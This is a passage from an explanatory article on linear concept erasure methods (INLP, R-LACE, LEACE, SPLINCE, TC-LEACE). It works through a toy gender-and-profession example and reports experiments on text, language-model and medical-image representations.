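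Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, using the 7,500 words that lay furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she". A linear classifier told the two groups apart perfectly before erasure and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions cut accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as "woman" minus "man", cut it only to 80.7%.

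On the toy data, INLP erases profession along with gender. The first probe puts all its weight on x2, which gives gender exactly, and the projection sets x2 to zero. But x1 still predicts gender for 80 people out of 100, so the second probe uses x1, and the second projection sets x1 to zero too, leaving every vector at (0, 0). Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so a few rounds do less damage, but INLP often needs dozens.

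### Choosing the direction by a game

The best direction for predicting a concept is generally not the best one to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for the best one to remove by setting up a game between two players. One chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor to make its loss (its total error) small. The other chooses a projection P, which may delete only k directions, to make that loss large:

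min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(z, θ·Px)

When the predictor is a linear regression and the concept is a single number, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete the direction of the covariance between the representation and the concept. In the toy data, with gender coded as +1 and −1, that covariance is (0.6, 1), because x1 agrees with gender for 80 people and disagrees for 20, while x2 always agrees. After this direction is deleted, what remains of each vector depends only on x1 − 0.6·x2. The profession can still be recovered, since this number is positive for every nurse and negative for every surgeon.

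There is no such formula for classification. The researchers' method, R-LACE, makes the game easier to solve by letting P range over weighted averages of projection matrices. It alternates between the two players, improving each one's choice in small steps.

They compared it with INLP on a set of short web biographies labelled by gender and profession. Most later work on erasure also uses this dataset. A linear classifier predicted the profession from BERT's representation of the text. To measure bias, they calculated the difference between the shares of men and women in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined these differences into one number, the gap.

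| Erasure | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. R-LACE reduced a linear probe's accuracy to that level by removing one direction, and profession accuracy barely fell. INLP had to remove about a hundred directions, and profession accuracy fell by seven points. The earlier INLP work had suggested that gender is spread over dozens or hundreds of directions, but these results suggest that INLP needed so many because it chose them badly. However, R-LACE reduced the gap by only a quarter, even though a linear probe could no longer predict gender. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the probe's accuracy and the gap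 is unclear.

They also tried the older adversarial approach, which fine-tunes BERT itself against a network trained to predict gender. By the end of training, that network's accuracy was close to chance, but a new classifier trained on the same representations still predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a much simpler method, which removes the direction joining the mean vectors of the two groups. The paper reports that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

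### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* explains why this works. It defines success as linear guardedness. A representation x linearly guards a concept Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor Ax + b of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

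The central theorem is that a representation guards the concept exactly when every concept group has the same mean vector. To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor. By Jensen's inequality, which restates convexity for averages, its average loss within a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the group's mean. So

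E[L(Ax + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(A·E[x | Z] + b, Z)] = E[L(A·E[x] + b, Z)]

The last step uses the assumption that each group's mean E[x | Z] equals the overall mean E[x]. The right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction, so no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant.

Conversely, if the means differ, the best constant guess isn't optimal under the logistic loss. A constant predictor has zero weights, and at that point the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the means. Because this gradient isn't zero, a small step against it lowers the loss.

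Equal means are in turn the same as zero covariance. If Z_j is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else, then for each coordinate x_i

Cov(x_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[x_i | Z = j] − E[x_i])

The covariance between a coordinate and membership in a group is zero exactly when the group's mean for that coordinate matches the overall mean. A developer can therefore achieve linear guardedness by calculating this covariance and removing it, without training a probe.

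### The LEACE formula

Many linear maps remove the covariance, including the one that sends every vector to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the map that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean representation, Σ is the covariance matrix of its coordinates, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that correlate with the concept after rescaling by Σ^(−1/2). The calculation has three steps:

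1. Whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that it varies equally in all directions and its coordinates no longer correlate.
2. Project out the directions that correlate with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that erasing a concept with two values removes at most one whitened direction.

In the toy data the means are zero and the covariance matrix is

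Σ = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]]

The variance is 1.6 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.4 along (1, −1). Whitening divides by the square roots of these, which moves a female nurse from (1, 1) to about (0.79, 0.79). The covariance with gender, (0.6, 1), becomes about (0.32, 0.95), a vector of length 1. The female nurse's component along it is exactly 1, so the projection subtracts the whole vector and leaves (0.47, −0.16). Undoing the whitening gives (0.4, 0). The same steps for any person give

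r(x1, x2) = (x1 − 0.6·x2, 0)

| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurses | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Female surgeons | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Male surgeons | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

The women's mean is (40 × 0.4 − 10 × 1.6) / 50 = 0, and the men's is (10 × 1.6 − 40 × 0.4) / 50 = 0. Setting x2 to zero without adjusting x1 would have left the mean of x1 at 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men.

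The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. Guessing "woman" whenever the remaining coordinate is positive is still right for 80 of the 100 people. Logistic regression doesn't learn that rule because the 20 exceptions lie four times as far from zero and cancel the effect of the other 80 on the fit, so it gives everyone the same score.

### Why the projection is oblique

INLP and R-LACE use orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point in the remaining space. This is the smallest possible change only if the remaining space is already fixed. Guardedness determines which direction must be removed, here (0.6, 1), but not where the points end up. An orthogonal projection has to put them on the line perpendicular to (0.6, 1). LEACE instead moves them along (0.6, 1) until they reach the x1 axis. Its projection is oblique because (0.6, 1) is not perpendicular to that axis.

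In the toy data, the orthogonal projection moves the data points by a mean squared distance of 1.53, and LEACE moves them by 1.36. LEACE moves them less because its whitening step accounts for the correlation between x1 and x2. *LEACE* proves that the same map is also optimal when some directions count more than others in measuring distance.

On the biographies, LEACE brought linear gender prediction down to chance about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. Linear guardedness still held because the vectors hadn't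 changed, but it equalises averages over all men and all women, whereas the gap compares men and women within one profession.

LEACE is also used in methods that aim to block nonlinear predictors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions similar. This projection doesn't guarantee that the groups' means are equal, so the method first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

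### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer of a language model leaves it in the earlier layers, and later layers may recompute it. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited vectors to the second layer, and repeats the process through the last layer. Erasers that were all fitted on the original model may fail when used together, because an edit at one layer changes the vectors that the next layer computes. INLP isn't suitable for concept scrubbing because removing dozens of directions at every layer turns the model's output into gibberish.

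*LEACE* used scrubbing to test how much language models rely on parts of speech. The experiments used models from the LLaMA and Pythia families and fitted the erasers on about four million tokens labeled by an automatic tagger. One control removed the same number of random directions at each layer. Another used spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that also removes all covariance with the concept but ignores correlations between coordinates. The table shows each model's prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

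| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did almost no harm, so the models rely on something in the directions that encode parts of speech. It is harder to say how much they rely on parts of speech themselves. SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information, yet SAL did far more damage, so an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. LEACE may overestimate it too. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a model that uses only token frequencies, which losing parts of speech alone shouldn't cause. Some of the damage probably came from other information that LEACE removed because it correlates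 with parts of speech.

*LEACE* called for tests on narrower concepts. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran such tests on a small network they trained from scratch to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only the direct object, but in the test sentences they described the indirect object. The full network translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly, while a part of it that the researchers isolated by switching off other weights translated 91.4% correctly.

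They then scrubbed either the boundaries of phrases or the grammatical links between words. Both edits hurt the full network badly. Scrubbing phrase boundaries also cut the isolated part's accuracy to almost zero, but scrubbing grammatical links did not. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the isolated part combines syntax with a solution that doesn't depend on syntax. They could infer this from scrubbing only because the labels were specific enough to remove one kind of syntax and leave the other.

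### Keeping the task while removing the concept

Erasing a concept lowers task accuracy more when the concept correlates with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this for INLP with tweets labelled by sentiment and by dialect (African American or Standard American English). Erasing dialect lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75% when each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, and from 84% to 67% when African American English made up 80% of them.

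LEACE limits the total change to the vectors but has no information about which changes matter for the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add the task to the calculation. Their method, now known as SPLINCE, looks for the smallest change that meets two conditions:

P·Cov(x, Z) = 0 and P·Cov(x, W) = Cov(x, W)

The first condition is the usual one for guarding the concept Z. The second keeps the representation's covariance with the task label W unchanged in both direction and size. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the size would be a weaker requirement.

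If W is also coded as +1 and −1, the covariance with profession in the toy data is (1, 0.6). LEACE shrinks it to (0.64, 0). SPLINCE takes the number that LEACE keeps, x1 − 0.6·x2, divides it by 0.64, and multiplies (1, 0.6) by the result. A female nurse moves to (0.625, 0.375) and a male nurse to (2.5, 1.5), so the average nurse stays at (1, 0.6). However, SPLINCE changes the vectors more than LEACE does, with a mean squared distance of 2.13 compared with 1.36.

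Both methods keep the same number for each person, so a new linear classifier could learn the same predictions from either. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, refitting a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives identical predictions. The second condition therefore matters only when the refitting uses regularisation or when there is no refitting, as is usual with large language models.

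With a penalty, SPLINCE did better than LEACE on biographies of professors and others, and its advantage grew as gender and profession became more correlated. For language models, the researchers measured how strongly a profession in the prompt shifted the odds of "he" over "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, while preserving facts, such as waitresses being women. The table shows how much the odds multiply for each one-point rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score, so 1 means no effect.

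| | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype but slightly overcorrected for it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect, but in Llama 2 it made that effect much stronger than it was before the edit, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. These edits were all at the last layer. SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, perhaps because meeting its second condition can greatly distort the representations.

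### What erasure requires

All these methods need examples labelled with the concept, and SPLINCE also needs task labels. A developer needs the labels only to fit the eraser, which can then process new inputs without them. But the guarantee covers only the data used for fitting, as He and colleagues stress. If new inputs come from a different source, their group means may differ even after erasure.

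The developer also has to choose which layer to edit. The guarantee is most useful at the last layer, where only a linear classifier follows. Ravfogel and colleagues advise against feeding the edited vectors to anything nonlinear. Most layers of a language model feed nonlinear computations, so a developer who edits them has to test the effect on the model's output.

Finally, someone has to apply the edit, either by changing the activations each time the model runs or by building the change into the weights. The second option works when a linear layer reads the erased vector directly. If that layer computes Ax + c and the eraser computes Px + b, a single layer can do both:

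A(Px + b) + c = (AP)x + (Ab + c)

Ravfogel and colleagues did this for a profession classifier that works from word counts, which let them see which words' weights had changed most. The largest changes were for "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", though some other words with large changes had no obvious connection with gender. A customer who sees only a model's answers can't use either option. Building in the edit also leaves the weights of earlier layers unchanged, so those layers still compute the concept.

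### Does erasure measure a concept's true effect?

Amnesic probing and concept scrubbing both use the change in a model's output after erasure to estimate its reliance on the concept. Checking that estimate requires knowing the concept's true effect on the output, which nobody knows for real text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created artificial text for which they could calculate this effect.

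In one of their three datasets, the tested model reads a forum post about symptoms and predicts the disease. A set of equations generates a disease and then symptoms that go with it. GPT-4o writes a post from those values, an outline taken from a real post, and invented details about the author. To measure the effect of dizziness, the researchers change only that value and have GPT-4o rewrite the post with the same outline and author details, and with no randomness in word choice. The reference effect is the difference between the tested model's predictions for the two posts.

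Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on this dataset, where erasing a symptom has a clear meaning, and only on models whose activations they could edit. Its average error was 0.65, where 0 is perfect. The best method had an error of 0.36. It compares the model's predictions for a post and a similar post in which the symptom differs, without editing the model. In identifying which of two changes had the larger effect, this matching method was right 75% of the time and LEACE 46%, about what guessing would give. LEACE did better at ranking symptoms by their overall importance. For one model, DeBERTa, two of the three symptoms LEACE ranked highest were among the true top three.

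The toy data may explain the poor results on individual posts. If a model's output is just x1, gender has no effect on it. LEACE still changes the output from 1 to 0.4 for a female nurse and to 1.6 for a male nurse, because it adjusts x1 to cancel the correlation with gender. Symptoms of the same disease also correlate, so erasing dizziness probably alters what the representation encodes about headaches too. The change in output after LEACE then combines the effect of the erased concept with the effects of concepts correlated with it, and can be large even if the model doesn't use the erased concept.

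## How correlated features undermine erasure

LEACE removed all linear information about gender from the toy data, but it did so by mixing gender into the number that represents profession. Female nurses now score 0.4 and male nurses 1.6, while female surgeons score −1.6 and male surgeons −0.4.

Women score 1.2 lower than men in both professions, so anyone who knows a person's profession can now tell their gender from their score. A nonlinear classifier needs only the score. The rule "woman if the score is below −1 or between 0 and 1" is right for all 100 people, and a small neural network could learn it.

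Erasure also changes the scores of classifiers that never used gender. If a developer feeds the erased vectors to the classifier that reads only x1, the scores keep the right signs, so its yes-or-no answers don't change. But before erasure all 50 nurses scored 1, so a hospital that interviewed only applicants with a nursing score above 0.9 would have interviewed all of them. After erasure, it would interview only the 10 men.

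The correlation between gender and profession causes both problems. Reweighting the four groups to equal size removes the correlation between x1 and x2 and changes the covariance with gender from (0.6, 1) to (0, 1). LEACE then deletes x2 and leaves x1 unchanged. In the original population, profession still predicts gender correctly for 80 people out of 100, so a linear probe fitted there would beat guessing, but the erased vectors contain no information about gender beyond what profession provides.

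### Why a probe picks up features it doesn't need

INLP and adversarial training have a further problem because they use a probe to find the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a probe can use task features even when those features don't improve its accuracy. They use their max-margin argument with task and concept swapped. The probe gives task features some weight if those features would correctly classify the examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's features.

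In the toy data, all 100 people are equally close to the boundary of the probe that uses x2 alone. Profession predicts the wrong gender for 20 of them, so the condition fails and the max-margin probe uses only x2. A small change to the data would meet the condition. Suppose the 20 exceptions have x2 = ±2, perhaps because their records mention gender more often. The people nearest the boundary are then the other 80, and profession predicts the right gender for all of them. The max-margin probe becomes x1 + 2·x2, which equals 3 for every woman and −3 for every man. Its margin is about 1.34, compared with 1 for x2 alone.

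INLP then projects out the direction (1, 2).

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Male nurses | (1, −2) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Female surgeons | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Male surgeons | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

The first coordinates are the same four numbers LEACE produced. Kumar and colleagues call this "mixing" and prove that further projections can't undo it. In this example INLP would stop here anyway, because women and men now have the same mean and a new linear probe would do no better than guessing.

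The other failure is that repeated projection can destroy the whole representation. Each projection shortens the vectors if the new probe uses some direction that earlier rounds haven't removed, so after enough rounds nothing is left. In the original toy data, two rounds of INLP moved everyone to (0, 0).

### Tests on classifiers that ignore the concept

To test whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers only on examples where the concept had a single value, so that the classifiers didn't use the concept. Removing the concept should leave these clean classifiers unchanged.

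In their synthetic dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and the unwanted concept was the sentence's length. They varied how often the two labels agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. At every level of correlation, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, and it did so faster when the correlation was higher.

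Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops doesn't avoid the problem. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop around the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP started.

The real datasets gave similar results. In one task, the model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was negation words such as "never". INLP reduced the clean classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two Twitter datasets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. These results also undermine amnesic probing with INLP, because accuracy dropped even for classifiers that didn't use the concept.

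Adversarial training did little better. Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps some of the concept can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that has removed it, while giving the task classifier a larger margin. Training can therefore select the encoder that keeps the concept. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but left a substantial amount, and it did not significantly reduce reliance on the unwanted concept in the other three datasets. When they started from a clean classifier for the contradiction task, adversarial training caused it to start using negation.

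### Why INLP does harm even without correlation

The synthetic result seems to conflict with the toy data, where erasure was harmless once the groups were equal in size. One reason is that LEACE uses covariances, which depend on how many people are in each group, while a max-margin probe depends only on where the nearest examples lie. If the altered data, in which the exceptions have x2 = ±2, has 25 people in each group, gender and profession are unrelated and LEACE leaves x1 unchanged. But the max-margin probe is still x1 + 2·x2, so INLP still mixes the two.

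Running too many rounds of INLP can also do harm. In the unaltered toy data with equal groups, the first round removes x2, and the next probe performs no better than chance. Stopping there is harmless, but another round would remove x1, the only direction left. Kumar and colleagues ran 20 projections on the synthetic data, probably more than were needed to remove one concept.

In these examples, the harm at zero correlation comes from using a max-margin probe to set the direction and from projecting more often than necessary. LEACE avoids both because it trains no probe and needs only one projection. When the concept and the task are correlated, switching to LEACE isn't enough, as the values of 0.4 and 1.6 for nurses show.

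### How a softmax layer recovers an erased concept

Work on INLP and amnesic probing assumed that if no linear probe can find a concept in a model's last layer, the model's output can't reveal it either, because the remaining computation is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues show in their paper on log-linear guardedness that the output can still reveal the concept when it has more than two classes.

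Imagine four clusters of points of equal size, one in each quadrant of a plane. The concept is present in the top-right and bottom-left clusters and absent in the other two. Both groups have the same mean, so no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess. Now add a classifier with four classes, whose weight vectors point into the four quadrants:

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1), α(1, −1)

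For the point (1, 1), the four class scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the total. With α = 3, the first class gets a probability of 99.5%. The predicted class therefore identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. Each score is linear and has the same average in both groups, but choosing the largest score is nonlinear.

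A linear classifier with two classes chooses between them by which side of a single line a point falls on. If that choice helped predict the concept, a linear probe using the same line could predict it just as well. Ravfogel and colleagues use this to prove that a binary classifier can't leak a guarded concept, but their proof covers only predictors whose probabilities are restricted to two values.

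They also prove a version for accuracy. Suppose both groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats guessing the concept by more than ε. Then the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive each answer, summed over both answers, is at most 4ε. LEACE doesn't guarantee a small ε, because it controls loss and not accuracy. In the toy data, the sign of the erased score still gives the right gender for 80% of people, so ε is 0.3 and the limit is 1.2. A profession classifier based on that sign labels 80% of women and 20% of men as nurses, and 20% of women and 80% of men as surgeons. The total difference is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which equals the limit.

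Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the short biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. Classifiers that chose between two professions revealed little about gender. The researchers then trained softmax classifiers to reveal gender instead of predicting professions, and those with four to eight classes recovered almost all of the gender information. An ordinary profession classifier wouldn't necessarily reveal that much. But a language model's last layer chooses among thousands of tokens, so the result for two professions doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs would reveal little about gender.

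### Hiding a concept from everyone, or only within each task group

In the toy data, someone who knows only that a person is a nurse can guess that the person is a woman and be right 80% of the time. He et al. call this imputation. Conditional leakage, in their terms, occurs when the representation reveals more about the concept among people with the same task label, as the erased scores do. LEACE aims for global guardedness, which means hiding the concept across the whole population. The alternative is task-conditional guardedness, which means hiding it within each task group.

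He and colleagues prove that a representation can't have both if the concept and the task are associated and the task is still linearly readable. Let β be the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the toy data. Suppose a linear score depends on average only on profession, with mean g1 for nurses and g0 for surgeons. Then

mean for women − mean for men = β(g1 − g0)

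Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β isn't zero, g1 must equal g0 and the score carries no information about profession. Any useful linear score must therefore differ between men and women in the same profession. If nurses outscore surgeons by d among both men and women, women must score βd lower than men in each profession. In the toy data this is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, the gap that LEACE created.

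SPLINCE can't avoid this because it also enforces global guardedness, and a perfect nonlinear eraser can't avoid it either. If a representation is fully independent of gender but still carries information about profession, it must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession.

The loss in accuracy falls mainly on people who fit the stereotype. Before erasure, every nurse scored 2 points above every surgeon. Afterwards, a female nurse scores only 0.8 above a male surgeon, while a male nurse scores 3.2 above a female surgeon. In general, erasure multiplies the original gap by 1 − β for the first kind of pair and by 1 + β for the second. There are 1,600 pairs of the first kind and only 100 of the second, so an imprecise classifier would make more mistakes overall after erasure.

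A remedy is to erase only the differences within each task group. He and colleagues' version, TC-LEACE, uses the same formula as LEACE but targets the covariance between the representation and the concept separately for each task label. In the toy data, women and men in the same profession differ only in x2, and TC-LEACE gives

r(x1, x2) = (x1, 0.6·x1)

TC-LEACE moves every nurse to (1, 0.6) and every surgeon to (−1, −0.6), the original averages for the two professions. The classifier that uses x1 works exactly as before, and gender can be inferred from the vectors only through profession. The mean squared change is 0.64, compared with 1.36 for LEACE. Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled with both the task and the concept, but applying it to new examples requires neither label.

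Global guardedness is a linear version of demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to give each answer equally often to both groups. Task-conditional guardedness resembles equalized odds, which requires this only among people with the same true label. The conditional goal fits better if the aim is to treat male and female nurses alike. It is too weak if the aim is to prevent anyone from guessing gender at all, and even the global goal is not enough for that, because it only prevents linear classifiers from guessing it.

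### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. They imagined a hospital that shares image representations so others can train detectors for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. Chest tubes appeared in 1,423 images, and 1,253 of these also showed a pneumothorax, which makes β about 0.77.

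Success is measured with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can identify chest tubes with an AUROC of (1 + β)/2, or 0.886 here. Attackers in the table used either a linear model or a small neural network, whichever did better in validation, except in the row for linear attacks.

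| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding tubes, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding tubes, same diagnosis, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that the LEACE version still lets an attacker tell, much better than chance, which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. An auditor who looked only at the first row would wrongly approve this version, because 0.804 is below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. The toy data shows how this can happen. The best linear attack on the LEACE scores has an AUROC of 0.64 over all 100 people, well below the 0.8 achievable from profession alone, yet within each profession the scores separate women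 from men perfectly.

LEACE also made linear detectors much worse, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. After erasure, linear detectors were worse at detecting a pneumothorax in patients who had already received a tube. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss with about the same leakage. Some of that advantage could have come from the detector using tubes as a shortcut, but TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE among patients without tubes (AUROC 0.854 versus 0.808).

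TC-LEACE's guarantee applies only to the data used to fit it, and the method needs enough examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis. Only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released representations themselves, a linear attacker's AUROC within the two diagnosis groups was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, which is close to chance.

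They also tried a method that others had proposed for medical images, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without the attribute. It made neural-network attacks within each diagnosis group more successful than they were without erasure, raising their AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142. Much of the average difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it from only some patients' vectors can add information about tube status to the vectors. For instance, if the toy vectors contained only x1, they would reveal nothing about gender beyond what profession reveals. Subtracting the average difference between women and men would turn them into the four LEACE scores, which reveal gender completely.

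### 85 pairs of facial attributes

The X-rays involve only one pair of labels. To see how the results depend on correlation, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They tested 85 pairs of attributes on each of four image models, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. The absolute value of β was between 0 and 0.684 for these pairs.

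After LEACE, a linear probe tested on the data used for fitting always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new images, linear attackers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. Among images with the same task label, LEACE left more than 91% of the original leakage, measured by how far AUROC exceeded 0.5. Most of this was nonlinear information that LEACE isn't designed to remove, so it would have remained even without correlation.

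The damage to linear classifiers did depend on correlation. In the third of concept-task pairs with the strongest association, erasure based on comparisons between people with and without the concept lowered the AUROC of linear task classifiers by 0.031 to 0.039. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. It made almost no difference in the middle third, and did very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, perhaps because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test that He and colleagues had chosen in advance, after they corrected for the number of tests. TC-LEACE therefore seems worth using only when the concept and the task are strongly associated.

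A developer can estimate the loss LEACE will cause before using it. He and colleagues predicted this loss using β and how well a classifier separates the task labels within each group before erasure. Their predictions explained 92% to 96% of the variation in loss across the 85 pairs.

### The limits of perfect erasure

Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE stops a neural network from recovering the concept. Blocking every possible predictor requires the representation to be statistically independent of the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive this. With x for the original representation, r(x) for the erased one and Z for the concept, the limit is

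I(r(x); x) ≤ H(x | Z)

The left side is the mutual information, or how many bits the erased representation carries about the original. The right side is the entropy that remains in the original once the concept is known, or the average number of bits still needed to specify it. In the toy data, specifying which of the four groups a person belongs to takes 1.72 bits on average, or 0.72 bits if their gender is already known. Perfect erasure can therefore keep at most 0.72 of the 1.72 bits.

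The paper gives a recipe that reaches the limit when the groups' distributions match after relabelling. Here, 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the shares are reversed for the men. The recipe therefore sends female nurses and male surgeons to one point, and male nurses and female surgeons to another. Each point receives the same share of the women as of the men, so a person's point doesn't reveal their gender. But half the people at each point are nurses, so it doesn't reveal their profession either. The 0.72 bits that survive show only whether a person fits the stereotype, which reveals gender to anyone who knows the person's profession.

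Other maps keep some information about profession, but correlation limits how much. If the output is independent of gender, a profession classifier must label the same share q of women and men as nurses. It then misclassifies at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |q − 0.2| of the men. These error rates average at least 0.3, so any eraser that makes gender fully unpredictable reduces accuracy on profession from 100% to at most 70%.

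The recipe assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that their distributions are known and that each one belongs to only one concept group. When the groups' distributions don't match, a randomised version still erases the concept perfectly but loses more information. In tests on synthetic data, the recipe reached the limit when the distributions matched. On real text representations, it leaked less than the other methods, but the distributions had to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee no longer strictly held.

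Earlier nonlinear erasers had neither this guarantee nor a known limit. Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, trained a neural network to push apart examples that share a concept value, until the groups intermingle. Such a network could also hide the concept by squeezing all the examples into nearly the same point, so their method, KRaM, penalises changes in the volume that the data occupies. KRaM can erase continuous concepts as well as categories, but it still lost much of the other information in the synthetic tests in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

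### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to reduce this damage by keeping edited vectors close to ones that the model would naturally produce. Their method works in small steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which each vector's predicted concept changes fastest.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among unedited representations, and keep only the part of that direction along which the neighbours vary.
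3. Reduce the vector's component along the remaining direction, by an amount that depends on how close the neighbours are.

The method repeats these steps many times and retrains the network every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the largest difference in how the two groups' vectors vary around their means.

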